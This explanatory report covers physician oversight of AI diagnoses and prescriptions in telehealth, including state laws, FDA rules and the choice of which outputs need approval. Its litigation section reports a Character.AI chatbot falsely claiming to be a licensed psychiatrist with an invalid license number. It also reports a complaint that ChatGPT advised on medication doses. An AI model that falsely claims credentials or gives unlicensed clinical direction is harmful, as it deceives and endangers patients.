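# Physician supervision of AI-generated diagnoses and treatment plans in telehealth

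## How AI diagnosis works in telehealth and where the physician comes in

Telehealth is remote medical care by video, telephone or written message. In some services, an AI system now handles the first part of the visit. It interviews the patient, condenses the answers into a note, and proposes a diagnosis and a treatment, which may include a prescription. A licensed physician usually remains responsible for what the patient receives, but services vary greatly in when and how closely the physician reviews the AI's work.

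An *AI diagnostic output* is a diagnosis, a ranked list of possible diagnoses, an urgency rating, a treatment plan or a prescription that an AI system produces for one patient. *Individualized medical advice* is a diagnosis or recommendation fitted to one patient's situation. Telling a woman that she has a bladder infection is individualized advice, while a leaflet about bladder infections is general health information. The *supervising physician* is the licensed physician responsible for reviewing AI output in a given service.

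How much physicians should review has become a pressing question in late 2026 because a few services have started to remove the physician from individual cases. Earlier in the year, no US regulator allowed a fully autonomous AI to practise medicine, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Inside the Trump-backed push to bring AI doctors into American medicine*. *AI is coming for primary care* (Pifer Parduhn, 2026) reports that by November Utah was piloting AI-written acne prescriptions and the smart-ring maker Oura had announced that it would buy an AI primary care company. Still, only 17% of physicians in the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* used AI to assist with diagnosis, up from 12% in 2024.

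### Live and asynchronous visits

A live visit happens in real time. The Center for Connected Health Policy's *Glossary Of Telehealth Terms* (2025) distinguishes live video from audio-only visits. In an asynchronous visit, the patient sends information and the clinician reads it and answers later, so the two may never speak. *Asynchronous direct-to-consumer telehealth*, a guidance page from the US Department of Health and Human Services, gives the older name, "store-and-forward", and lists text messages, photographs and uploaded lab results among the things patients send.

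A supervising physician on a live call can ask about whatever the software left out, but one reviewing an asynchronous case has only the record and must message the patient and wait, or arrange a live visit, to learn more. Asynchronous care is nonetheless routine for some complaints. *Clinical Characteristics of an Emergency Department-led Asynchronous Care Platform* (Shah, Suri and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study at Kaiser Permanente Northern California in which 69.1% of visits for urinary tract infection were asynchronous. About 9% of patients came back within seven days, whether the visit had been written, by telephone or by video. Return visits are a crude measure of quality, but they showed no sign that asynchronous care was worse.

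### One visit, from login to pharmacy

In a hypothetical case, a 34-year-old woman logs in to a telehealth app and types that it burns when she urinates. The software asks follow-up questions, and she answers that the burning has lasted two days, that she is urinating more often than usual, and that she has no vaginal discharge.

*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes how g-AMIE, an experimental Google system, interviews patients. It takes a general history until it has enough information for a preliminary list of diagnoses, then asks questions to distinguish between them. It gives the patient a summary to correct and explains that a physician will see the transcript. A separate program checks every reply before it reaches the patient and rewrites any that contains individualized medical advice, which g-AMIE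 may not give until a physician has approved it. In tests with actors playing patients, g-AMIE followed this rule in 90% of consultations, compared with 71.7% for early-career physicians under the same rule.

The system then writes a SOAP note, a standard format for medical records. "Subjective" holds what the patient reported, here the burning, the frequency and the absence of discharge. "Objective" holds measurements and examination findings, and is nearly empty here because nobody has examined her. "Assessment" gives the proposed diagnosis, an uncomplicated bladder infection (cystitis), and "Plan" gives the treatment, an antibiotic. The system also drafts a message to the patient to accompany the note.

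A few typed answers can provide most of the information needed to propose an antibiotic for a suspected urinary tract infection. *Comparison of Physical and Digital Treatment and Documentation of Uncomplicated Cystitis* gives a 90% probability of infection for a woman with at least two of the typical symptoms (burning, frequency, urgency) and no vaginal discharge or irritation. A urine dipstick would not change that probability much. The same paper gives the dipstick a sensitivity of 75%, so it detects three infections in four, and a specificity of 82%, so it correctly clears 82 of every 100 women without one. Out of 1,000 women with these symptoms, 900 have an infection, and 225 of them will test negative, as will 82 of the 100 without an infection. A woman with a negative result therefore still has about a 73% chance (225 in 307) of being infected, assuming that the dipstick performs in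 this group as it does in general.

But the 90% is the probability that the patient has some kind of urinary tract infection. It doesn't indicate how far the infection has spread or which drug is safe, and the software's questions in this visit didn't cover fever, flank pain or pregnancy.

Fever or flank pain would change a diagnosis of uncomplicated urinary tract infection. Under the 2025 classification of the Infectious Diseases Society of America, as NEJM Clinician summarizes it, an infection is uncomplicated only if it is confined to the bladder and the patient has no fever. Pain in the flank, between the ribs and the hip, suggests that the infection has reached a kidney, which makes it complicated. European urologists make a similar distinction using the terms "localized" and "systemic", according to the review *Uncomplicated Urinary Tract Infections*. Pregnancy can change the prescription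 even if the diagnosis stays the same. *First-Trimester Antibiotic Use for Urinary Tract Infection and Risk of Congenital Malformations*, a cohort study of 71,604 pregnancies, linked the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole to more malformations than the penicillin-type drugs used for comparison. Nitrofurantoin, another common choice for bladder infections, showed no such increase.

Pregnancy and suicidal thoughts are typical *hard stops*, findings that always bar the AI from proceeding alone, however confident it is. A hard stop works only if someone asks about the finding, and AI systems sometimes don't ask. Vedadi and colleagues listed ten "red flag" symptoms that a careful interviewer should cover in each of their 60 test cases, and g-AMIE covered 64.2% of them. The human clinicians in the comparison groups covered fewer. g-AMIE ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is now an old model,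 so the figure is better evidence that such gaps occur than of how large they are today.

The physician then reviews the AI's output in g-AMIE's review screen, which shows the transcript on the left, the SOAP note in the middle and the draft message on the right. The physician can edit the note and the draft, then either send the message or ask for a follow-up consultation. The *sign-off* is the physician's recorded decision to approve, change or reject the AI output. An *override* is a decision to replace, change or disregard it, so a physician who swaps the antibiotic has both signed off and overridden. If the note for the woman with burning urination doesn't mention fever, she could have none or nobody could have asked, and the physician would need to open the transcript to find out which.

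After sign-off, the message goes to the patient and the prescription goes to a pharmacy. If doubts arise at any stage, the system, the patient, a pharmacist or a reviewer may trigger *escalation*, which moves the case from the AI to a clinician.

Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, runs a similar service that uses a branching questionnaire instead of a conversational AI. For urinary complaints, the questionnaire screens for fever of at least 101 °F, flank pain, vomiting, known kidney disease, a recent urologic procedure and inability to urinate. Shah and colleagues do not list pregnancy among the urinary red flags, though the questionnaire may ask about it elsewhere. The software highlights red flags instead of imposing a hard stop, and the clinician decides whether to move the patient to live or in-person care. In the first 343 encounters, the median visit lasted 12 minutes, Shah and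 colleagues found no lab tests, and nitrofurantoin was the most common prescription. Clinicians moved 18 visits (5.2%) to live or in-person care.

Follow-up can reveal misdiagnoses. Five Mount Sinai patients received a different diagnosis within three days. The service had treated two of them for a bladder infection, but they turned out to have a yeast infection. Shah and colleagues could not count patients who sought help outside Mount Sinai, so the true number may be higher.

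### Five positions for the physician

In the visit above, the physician approves the output before the patient sees it. The physician could instead come in at four other points, and the unasked question would cause a different kind of harm at each.

In *deciding with AI advice*, the physician sees the patient or the case and makes the diagnosis, with the AI's suggestion available. Software that informs a clinician's decision about diagnosis, treatment or timing of care in this way is called a *clinical decision support system*. The woman's physician can ask her about fever. In practice, this arrangement can be hard to tell from approval. *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations* (Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues, 2025) studied Cedars-Sinai Connect, a virtual urgent care clinic where physicians had access to the AI's recommendations but may not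 have looked at them. The American Hospital Association's *Cedars-Sinai's AI tool offers 24/7 patient support, shows promising results* describes the same service as one where the AI recommends treatments and physicians review and approve them. Forming a view before checking the AI's suggestion is a different job from starting with the suggestion, and a patient may not be able to tell from the service's own description which one her physician is doing.

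*Approving before release*, or *pre-issuance review*, means that a physician must sign off on every output before it reaches the patient or the pharmacy. The physician can then catch a question the AI failed to ask in time. This review is vulnerable to *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it enough. Physicians are likely to approve a tidy note with a plausible diagnosis, and they are usually right to do so. The law firm Holland & Knight's *The AI Doctor Will See You Now* (2026) warns that review which is nominal, delayed or unable to change the recommendation may give a company little legal protection. California's AB 1979 requires licensed providers to use independent professional judgment when such software informs care.

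*Reviewing afterwards*, or *retrospective review*, covers every case, but only after the patient has received the AI's output. The woman may have been taking the wrong antibiotic for days before a physician notices that nobody asked about pregnancy. The physician can still call her, which limits the harm but doesn't prevent it.

*Reviewing a sample*, or *sampled review*, is retrospective review of only a share of cases. If one in ten cases is randomly selected, there is a 90% chance that no physician ever opens a given patient's record. The sample can still be used to measure the system's performance, usually by *concordance*, the share of reviewed cases in which physician and AI reach the same decision. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* discusses 102,059 virtual primary care encounters in which clinicians chose a diagnosis somewhere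 on the AI's list 84.2% of the time and its top-ranked diagnosis 60.9% of the time. The clinicians had access to the list when they chose, so some of the agreement may be due to the AI's influence. Concordance also doesn't establish accuracy, since a clinician and the AI can agree on a wrong diagnosis.

A physician who is *called only on escalation* isn't involved unless something triggers a transfer. The woman's case probably wouldn't trigger one, because the answer that should have done so was never in the record.

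A service can combine these positions. It might set a *sign-off threshold*, the level of risk or uncertainty above which an output must be reviewed before release, and check the rest afterwards. It can also change position over time. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026), Utah's acne pilot starts with approval before release, moves to weekly review afterwards, and then to monthly review of a sample of at least 10%. The pilot operates under a *regulatory mitigation agreement*, a contract in which the state suspends enforcement of named licensing rules for a limited trial.

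### The comparison with nurse practitioners and physician assistants

American physicians have long supervised clinicians who see patients on their own, chiefly nurse practitioners (NPs) and physician assistants (PAs). Vedadi and colleagues modelled their review process on this supervision, which they found has no standard protocol. In some settings the physician co-signs prescriptions, tests or referrals, which is close to approval before release. In others the physician reads charts later. According to the New York State Education Department's *Practice Requirements*, some NPs must have a written agreement with a physician, who must review their records at least every three months, but the state does not set the number of charts. If the NP and physician disagree about a patient's care and the written agreement does not cover the dispute, the physician's diagnosis or treatment prevails.

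The Mississippi State Board of Medical Licensure's *Part 2630 Collaboration* requires the physician to review a random monthly sample of 10% of a nurse practitioner's (NP's) charts or 20 charts, whichever is less. For an NP who sees 200 patients a month, both limits equal 20 charts. For one who sees 400, the physician reviews only 5%. A cap based on one person's workload makes little sense for software, since an AI service with 10,000 visits a month would have 0.2% of its cases reviewed under the same rule.

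The analogy with an NP is weak in other ways too. An NP has a license and can often examine the patient, and a physician with a question about a chart can ask the NP how the patient looked. If one NP forgets to ask about pregnancy, the mistake may affect only a few visits, but a fault in an intake program can recur in every similar visit until somebody finds it.

Patients are owed the same careful treatment with or without AI. Under malpractice law, treatment must meet the *standard of care*, which is what a reasonably careful clinician would do in the same circumstances. Holland & Knight point out that Utah's agreements do not change that standard. A careful clinician would ask a 34-year-old woman with burning urination about fever, flank pain and pregnancy before choosing an antibiotic, whether a person or an AI had taken her history.

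## What the law requires of the company and the physician

Courts apply the standard of care after something has gone wrong, but other rules, most of them from state licensing law, bind a telehealth service from its first visit. In California, only a licensed human may practise medicine, which includes diagnosing and treating patients, according to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026). A physician there may use AI as a tool and need not see or speak to the patient, as long as remote care meets the standard of care in the circumstances. Before prescribing, the physician needs an appropriate examination and a medical reason for the drug. A typed history could be enough for the woman with burning urination, but only if a careful physician would accept it.

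### California's AB 1979

AB 1979, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 30, 2026, adds duties for the organizations where clinicians work. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, and covers health facilities such as hospitals, clinics, physicians' offices and group practices. The signed text, which GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026) reproduces, defines a clinical decision support system as an AI system whose predictions, classifications, recommendations, evaluations or analyses aid decisions about diagnosis, treatment or the timing of care.

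In the bladder infection visit, the proposed diagnosis, the antibiotic and any urgency rating fall under that definition. Appointment booking, reminders, payment processing, patient education and pre-visit preparation fall outside it if they don't require a license. The AI interview is harder to classify. Collecting a list of current medicines looks like pre-visit preparation, but choosing questions that distinguish a bladder infection from a kidney infection is closer to an analysis that aids diagnosis.

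When such a system informs care, the organization must take "reasonable steps" to ensure that a licensed provider "retains the ability to exercise independent professional judgment". Anyone with a California health care license qualifies, within the limits of that license, so a nurse practitioner could fill the role instead of a physician for decisions that nurse practitioners may make.

The signed text requires the organization to protect the provider's ability to exercise independent judgment. Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026) describes a stronger duty, to ensure that the provider actually exercises it. Under the signed text, a clinic that gives its physicians the full transcript, enough time and a working reject button has a good case that it has complied, even if one physician approves a note without reading it.

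AB 1979 also contains two bans that are not qualified by the phrase "reasonable steps". A covered organization may not use AI to independently perform any clinical function that the law reserves for a licensed person. It also may not use AI to direct, guide, supervise or instruct unlicensed staff in such a function. For example, a clinic could not have an unlicensed call handler choose patients' antibiotics by following an AI's instructions. Trainees on a supervised course may still use these tools.

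The Act does not define "independently", and its meaning determines which of the five positions a physician can take in California. If an AI sends the woman a diagnosis and a prescription at 9 a.m. and a physician first opens her chart at 5 p.m., the AI seems to have acted independently for eight hours. On that reading, a licensed clinician must either make the diagnosis with AI advice or approve it before release, and a service that relies only on later review would need something like Utah's waivers. Selecting a diagnosis is the licensed function, so if the AI selects it, a company would have a weak argument that the physician who wrote the protocol and audits the results was in charge all along.

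The Act doesn't apply to automated documentation and communication that involve no professional judgment, such as a message that a lab result has arrived. This exemption wouldn't cover a message that interprets the result for the patient.

AB 1979 sets no fine of its own for breaking these rules. A physician who violates them answers to the Medical Board of California or the Osteopathic Medical Board. If the violation amounts to practicing a health profession without a license, the relevant board may seek an injunction or a restraining order. The boards and other enforcement agencies also keep their existing powers.

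Earlier drafts had tougher penalties. In May, the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) of the April draft listed civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Drafts up to the summer also put the new duties in the licensing law for health facilities and clinics, where violations can be misdemeanors punishable by up to a $1,000 fine, 180 days in jail or both, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1979 (Bonta)* (2026). The signed version puts them in the Business and Professions Code and names no penalty for a hospital or clinic. The Act therefore places the duty on the organization but spells out discipline only for the physician. Prosecutors may still be able to use California's general unfair competition law, which covers any unlawful business practice.

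### How the duty narrowed

The bill began in February as a placeholder with no AI provisions. CalMatters' *AB 1979* (2026) reproduces the official summary of each later version, and the main changes to the rule on professional judgment were these:

| Version | Rule on professional judgment |
|---|---|
| March | No use of AI "for any activity requiring" a licensed professional's judgment |
| Early April | No use of AI to replace that judgment |
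| Late April | No clinical decision "based solely" on the software's output, and a professional must exercise independent judgment when reviewing and approving a decision based on it |
| Mid-June | The "based solely" rule stays, but the professional need only retain the ability to exercise judgment |
| July | The "based solely" rule goes, and the organization must take reasonable steps to protect the professional's ability to judge |
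| Signed, September | Same duty as in July, with a narrower definition of the software |

Opponents argued that early versions of the bill would outlaw tools physicians already used. The Assembly committee quotes the California Medical Association's objection that the ban on replacing judgment would cover patient assessment, care coordination and clinical documentation even when a physician directly supervised the software. A coalition of physicians, hospitals and health plans agreed with the bill's author, Assembly Member Mia Bonta, that AI should support clinicians, but called the word "replace" too vague to follow. The committee responded with the "based solely" rule.

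That rule also drew objections, partly because the late April draft defined a clinical decision broadly enough to include assessing a patient, educating a patient or family, and handing a patient over to another professional. In *AB 1979 (Bonta)*, Farouk (2026) wrote for the California Hospital Association that the definitions covered nearly everything clinicians do with AI, from an alert in an electronic record to a discharge summary drafted by software. Farouk also argued that a hospital could not "ensure" independent judgment, because only the clinician can exercise it.

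Farouk's second point is fair. A hospital controls how much time a physician has, what her screen shows and whether she can reject a recommendation, even though it cannot make her think. The legislature could have required those conditions directly, but it chose a general duty to take reasonable steps. The Assembly passed the bill 48 to 15 in May, and the Senate Health Committee backed the July amendments 8 to 0, according to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026). The California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker* now lists the association's position as "Neutral as Amended".

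Although the amendments weakened parts of the bill, they also added a ban on AI independently performing licensed functions, which was in place by July. The late April draft had already barred AI from directing unlicensed staff. The words "reviewing and approving", which came closest to describing a sign-off, were removed in July. The final law is therefore fairly strict about having a licensed person involved but loose about what that person must do.

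In arguing for the bill, Bonta cited a 2023 study in which clinicians' diagnostic accuracy fell from 73% to 62% when they had support from a systematically biased AI model. Those clinicians were present and free to disagree with the model, so a rule that protects their ability to judge would not have prevented the drop.

### Batch approvals and one-minute reviews

AB 1979 sets no minimum time for a review and does not mention batch approval, in which a physician selects many notes and approves them with one click. It also does not require the service to show the physician the transcript, log what she opened or track how often she rejects the AI's output.

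If a company schedules 60 AI-drafted notes an hour for each physician, she has one minute per note, which may be enough to read the summary but not to search the transcript for a missing question. The company could argue that she retained her ability to judge because she was free to open any transcript. A licensing board could answer that a schedule with no time for opening transcripts takes that ability away in practice. The board's argument seems stronger at 60 notes an hour than at 10, but the Act doesn't specify how many is too many.

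The physician has less room to argue than the company does. She must meet the standard of care in every case, and each prescription needs an appropriate prior examination, whether she approves it alone or in a batch of 40. A company's compliance with AB 1979 would not excuse her from either requirement.

A companion law, SB 503, also takes effect on January 1, 2027. It requires developers and users of clinical decision support systems to look for and reduce biased effects on patients. Developers must also document each system's training data, performance and intended uses. Newsom vetoed AB 2575, which would have protected workers from retaliation for declining to follow such a system.

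### Texas and other laws that require review

Texas more directly regulates records created with AI. SB 1188, which took effect on September 1, 2025, allows health care practitioners to use AI for diagnostic purposes, including recommendations on a diagnosis or course of treatment based on the patient's medical record, if they act within the scope of their license and no other state or federal law prohibits the use. Practitioners must review all records created with AI in line with the Texas Medical Board's standards for medical records.

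Because Texas's SB 1188 requires review of "all" AI-generated records, reading a 10% sample of the notes would not be enough. The law sets no deadline for the review, so a physician who read every note at the end of the day might meet this requirement, but any prescription would still have to come from someone with the authority to prescribe. The duty concerns records, so a physician could review a SOAP note properly and still fail to question the diagnosis in it.

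Texas and California also differ on what patients must be told. A Texas practitioner who uses AI for diagnosis must disclose it to the patient. California's AB 3030, a 2024 law, requires AI-generated messages about a patient's clinical information to include a disclaimer and instructions for reaching a human. The disclaimer is unnecessary if a licensed provider has read and reviewed the message. If a physician reads and reviews the AI's message about the bladder infection before it goes out, AB 3030 requires no disclaimer, but a Texas practitioner must still tell the patient that AI helped with the diagnosis.

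Mental health laws come closest to explicitly requiring a sign-off. Under a 2025 Illinois law, HB 1806, a licensed professional must review and approve any therapeutic recommendation or treatment plan that AI generates. A broader California bill, SB 903, would have required licensed professionals to review and approve AI-generated diagnoses, treatment plans and triage in psychotherapy. Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2026, saying its definitions would harm legitimate clinical tools, according to Holland & Knight. Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont went further and banned AI therapy chatbots in 2026, the firm reports.

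### What a telehealth company may not dictate

Many states, including California and Texas, also restrict the *corporate practice of medicine*. Under this doctrine, a business corporation cannot hold a medical license, so it may not practise medicine or control physicians' professional decisions. The doctrine aims to keep the owners' interest in profit out of clinical decisions. The details vary by state, and some states enforce it weakly or not at all.

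Telehealth companies usually divide into two entities. A physician-owned professional corporation employs the clinicians and provides the care, while a separate management company supplies the app, marketing and billing for a fee. This division affects who must comply with AB 1979, which covers the "office of a group practice". The Medical Board of California describes a group practice office as two or more physicians organized as a partnership, a professional corporation or a not-for-profit corporation. The professional corporation fits that description, but the company that built the AI may not.

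The doctrine partly fills the gap on review time. The board's public guidance on corporate practice reserves several decisions for licensed physicians, including which diagnostic tests a patient needs, when to refer a patient, and how many patients a physician must see in a given period. A management company that imposed a quota of 60 reviews an hour would be making that last decision itself. The guidance also gives physicians the final say on selecting medical equipment, which arguably includes a diagnostic AI. In 2025 California enacted a similar list in SB 351, which applies to practices backed by private equity groups and hedge funds.

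In the bladder infection visit, the management company may decide what the visit costs, how the app looks and when the service is open. It must not order physicians to accept the AI's first-choice antibiotic, or forbid them to call the patient when a note doesn't mention fever. If it drops physicians from the schedule for rejecting too many drafts, it is exercising the same control indirectly.

Enforcement is harder when the pressure is less direct. The physician who owns the professional corporation may depend on the management company for nearly all of the corporation's business and follow the company's wishes without being ordered to. A flat payment for each completed review rewards speed, and a review screen that takes one click to approve and six to reject makes approval the faster choice. The doctrine developed to stop managers from giving orders to physicians, and how far it applies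 to the design of a review screen is unsettled.

### When the software is a medical device

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the software itself if it counts as a medical device, and software intended to diagnose or treat disease normally does. Congress exempted some decision support software in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. The FDA explains how it applies that exemption in its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, which it revised in January 2026. To qualify, software must pass all four of these tests:

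1. It does not acquire, process or analyze a medical image, a signal from a laboratory diagnostic device, or a pattern or signal from a sensor system.
2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables that professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them when deciding about an individual patient.

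Typed answers about burning and frequency pose no problem under the first test, but software that analyzes images for a medical purpose fails it no matter who reviews the output. Nolla Health, an acne service in Utah's pilots, uses AI to score facial images and bases prescriptions on the scores.

The 2026 revision relaxed the FDA's approach to the third test. Under the 2022 version, software that gave one specific recommendation instead of a set of options was not exempt. The FDA no longer intends to enforce device requirements against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other tests are met. This change may not cover a system that proposes a single antibiotic for a bladder infection, since more than one drug is often reasonable.

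The fourth test matters most for a supervising physician. The FDA recommends that the developer state the software's purpose, its intended users and patients, and the data it needs. The developer should also describe in plain language how the software reaches its recommendations and how well it performed in validation. The software should show the professional the relevant information about each patient and any gaps in it. In the bladder infection visit, that would mean telling the physician that nobody had asked about fever. Software for urgent decisions generally fails this test because the professional has no time to review its recommendations independently.

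This test covers what the product is designed to allow, not whether physicians actually review its output. Article 14 of the EU AI Act similarly makes human oversight partly a design requirement. Software that shows its reasoning and identifies missing data can remain exempt even if a company gives physicians too little time to look at either. AB 1979 and the corporate practice doctrine are better suited to that problem because they apply to the organization where the physician works.

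Software that gives a diagnosis or treatment recommendation directly to a patient or caregiver cannot use the exemption, because the third and fourth tests refer to a health care professional. This holds even if the software clearly explains the basis for its output. The distinction makes practical sense because a physician who sees the basis for an antibiotic recommendation can notice that it ignores pregnancy, while a patient may not know that pregnancy affects the choice.

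The FDA assesses each function of a product separately. A telehealth system could therefore contain an exempt function that drafts a diagnosis for the physician and a device function that sends advice straight to the patient. If a company stops requiring a physician's approval before release, the drafting function may lose its exemption and become a device function, even if the AI model is the same. This does not necessarily bar the company from offering it, because the company could seek FDA authorization, and the agency sometimes chooses not to enforce device rules against low-risk software.

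A state waiver does not exempt a company from federal law. Holland & Knight warns companies not to assume that a state pilot satisfies FDA requirements or federal prescribing rules. The Ryan Haight Act, for example, requires a practitioner to evaluate a patient in person at least once before prescribing a controlled substance over the internet, with some exceptions.

### When a chatbot is accused of practising medicine

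All these rules are easiest to apply when a service has a physician. On May 1, 2026, Pennsylvania sued Character Technologies over a chatbot with no physician. The company runs Character.AI, a platform where users create and talk to AI characters. Holland & Knight calls the suit the first action by a state medical board alleging that an AI chatbot practised medicine without authorization.

The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) describes how a state investigator opened a free account and searched for "psychiatry". He chose a character named "Emilie", whose description read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." When he wrote that he had been feeling sad, empty, tired and unmotivated, the chatbot mentioned depression and offered to book an assessment. He asked if it could assess whether medication might help, and it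 replied that this was "within my remit as a Doctor".

The chatbot also claimed to have studied at Imperial College London and to have practised for seven years. When asked about Pennsylvania, it claimed to be licensed there and gave an invalid license number. Users had interacted with the character about 45,500 times by mid-April.

Pennsylvania alleges that the company unlawfully practised medicine by letting a chatbot character present itself as a licensed doctor in conversations with the public. The state's Medical Practice Act prohibits both practising medicine without a license and offering to do so. The state does not allege that the chatbot harmed the investigator or gave him a wrong diagnosis, and it can obtain an injunction without showing that anyone was injured. Governor Josh Shapiro's administration announced that it was also seeking a preliminary injunction to stop the conduct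 while the case proceeds.

Character Technologies responds that its characters are fictional and meant for roleplaying, and that every chat carries a prominent disclaimer. According to Mondaq's *Pennsylvania Sues Character.ai Over Chatbot That Posed As Licensed Psychiatrist*, the company argues that a user who has read that a conversation is fictional cannot reasonably claim to have relied on it. That argument would be stronger if an injured user were suing for damages. Pennsylvania's case depends on what the chatbot presented itself as, and the state doesn't need to show that anyone believed it. The disclaimer could still matter, because a court might conclude that an openly fictional doctor isn't offering to practise medicine. New York's Senate passed a bill in May that would stop chatbot operators from avoiding liability under it by telling users that they are talking to a machine.

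The case remains undecided. In August, Nath, Quinn and Humphries (2026) described it as pending in *AI Chatbot's Medical Claims Highlight Enforcement Risks*, and Holland & Knight's November review of the field mentions no ruling. Character.AI has since entered Chapter 11 bankruptcy, in which a company reorganizes or sells its assets under court supervision. In October, a coalition of state attorneys general asked that any sale protect children and private chatbot conversations, as WGMD's *Delaware Joins States Seeking Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports. On November 17, a Delaware judge approved the appointment of a privacy ombudsman, Sullivan (2026) reports in *Character.AI Gets Ch. 11 Ombudsman To Protect Data Privacy*. The bankruptcy does not automatically halt Pennsylvania's suit, because federal law generally lets states continue to enforce their regulatory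 powers against a bankrupt company. But the outcome could matter less if the platform closes or is sold first.

A private suit against OpenAI raises the question, mostly absent from the Pennsylvania case, of whether a chatbot can practise medicine without claiming to be a doctor. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* describes the complaint of David Rosenthal, who alleges that ChatGPT helped him choose medications, gave him doses and supported his decision to stop a mood stabilizer his doctor had prescribed. He argues that this violated California's ban on practising medicine without a license, but acknowledges in the complaint that ChatGPT sometimes urged him to follow his doctor's orders.

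A telehealth company could face either kind of claim. It can reduce the first risk by making sure its chatbot never uses a medical title or claims a license. Since January 2026, California's AB 489 has regulated chatbots that impersonate licensed professionals. The second risk depends on what the software does. If the intake chatbot tells the woman that she has a bladder infection and should take nitrofurantoin before any clinician has seen her answers, labeling it an "AI assistant" may not help the company much. AB 1979's clinical duties would apply to the clinic or group practice that used the chatbot, but they do not mention a technology company that offers one directly to consumers. For such a company, the Act mainly affects privacy. Sheppard's *California Enacts New Safeguards For Clinical AI And Health Care Chatbot Privacy* (2026) explains that a business offering a health care chatbot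 must protect medical information as a health care provider would, but that the Act treats the business as a provider only for that purpose.

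## Dividing AI outputs into those that need approval and those that do not

A telehealth company has to decide what its AI may do without a physician's approval before it measures the AI's accuracy. An error rate is useful only for errors the company could accept at some rate, and some errors are too serious or too hard to notice to accept at any rate. The company can sort outputs by how badly a wrong one could hurt the patient and who could still catch it in time.

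State law limits which AI outputs a company can exempt from physician approval. California's AB 1979 leaves a company little room to let its AI issue a diagnosis or a prescription alone, while in Utah the state and the company negotiate which outputs need approval. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, most applicants revise their proposals several times. The revisions cover which patients are eligible, which clinical decisions the AI may make, which drugs it may handle and what happens in an emergency.

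### Nine kinds of output

The table lists common outputs, ordered roughly by how serious their consequences are. The last column gives a reasonable default where the law lets the company choose.

| Output | What can go wrong | Who can still catch it | Approval before release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting a history | The AI skips a question or records an answer wrongly | The patient, if she sees a summary; a physician who opens the transcript | No |
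| General information | The text is wrong, or the patient misapplies it | The patient or her next clinician | No, if every reader gets the same text |
| Urgency advice | A patient with an emergency waits, or one with a mild illness goes to the emergency department | For needless trips, the emergency staff; for needless waits, often nobody | No for "go now"; yes for "this can wait" |
| Named diagnosis | The patient stops looking for the real cause | A clinician, if she comes back | Yes |
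| Ordering a test | A false alarm leads to more tests, or nobody reads the result | The clinician who receives the result | Yes, unless a physician's standing protocol covers it |
| Renewing a stable drug | A new illness, drug or pregnancy has made it unsafe | The pharmacist or the original prescriber | No, if the drug is on a closed list and no hard stop applies |
| First prescription | The drug or the diagnosis behind it is wrong | The pharmacist, who may not know the diagnosis | Yes, outside a narrow trial |
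| Changing a dose | The patient takes too much, or the disease gets out of control | The pharmacist, by comparing earlier prescriptions | Yes |
| Stopping a drug | The disease returns, or withdrawal causes harm | Often nobody until the patient is ill | Yes |

AI advice to seek emergency care should go to the patient without physician approval, but a physician should approve advice that a problem can wait. A patient with signs of a stroke needs to be told to call 911 at once, and waiting for a physician's review could harm her more than an unnecessary trip to the emergency room would. If the AI wrongly tells her that the problem can wait, she stays at home, where no clinician sees her.

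Renewals are easier to delegate than first prescriptions because a clinician has already made the diagnosis and chosen the drug, and the patient has already taken it. Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lets Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days, but not to start a drug or alter a treatment plan. Before each renewal, the software asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and monitoring tests.

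Doctronic's AI may lack the patient's full health record. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examines whether the state should require access to it. The memorandum acknowledges that emergency care, urgent care and chronic disease management carry different risks, and it includes the choice of permitted drugs among the factors that reduce those risks.

Stopping a drug comes last in the table, below starting one, because it produces no prescription for a pharmacist to question. If an AI wrongly tells a patient to stop taking a blood thinner, the first sign of the mistake may be a stroke.

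Refusing a renewal can have the same effect as stopping a drug, since a patient whose blood pressure tablets run out can no longer take them. Doctronic must therefore report each month how many renewals its AI granted and denied, and how often reviewing physicians agreed with each kind of decision. If physicians reviewed only the approvals, they would not find the wrongful refusals.

### Advice to wait, and information that becomes advice

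Advice to "keep an eye on it for a few days" is a decision not to treat or examine the patient for now, so a company should put it through the same approval as a treatment. Researchers who test AI urgency advice count waiting as an action. *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage* (Harada, 2026) uses a scale of ten actions, from watchful waiting to calling an ambulance. If the woman with burning urination has an early kidney infection, the infection could get worse while she waits.

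General information is harder to classify because it becomes individualized medical advice once the AI uses it to interpret the patient's own symptoms. Vedadi and colleagues also count lifestyle changes fitted to the patient as individualized advice, so even telling a patient to drink more water can qualify.

A practical test for whether an output can be sent without approval is whether every reader would get the same text. "Bladder infections often cause burning" passes. If the AI sends "Burning without discharge usually means a bladder infection" to a woman who has just reported burning without discharge, it has told her what she probably has, even though the same sentence could appear in a leaflet. Choosing a leaflet for her can also tell her this. The company can avoid the problem by letting patients pick their own topics or by sending the same material to everyone with a urinary complaint.

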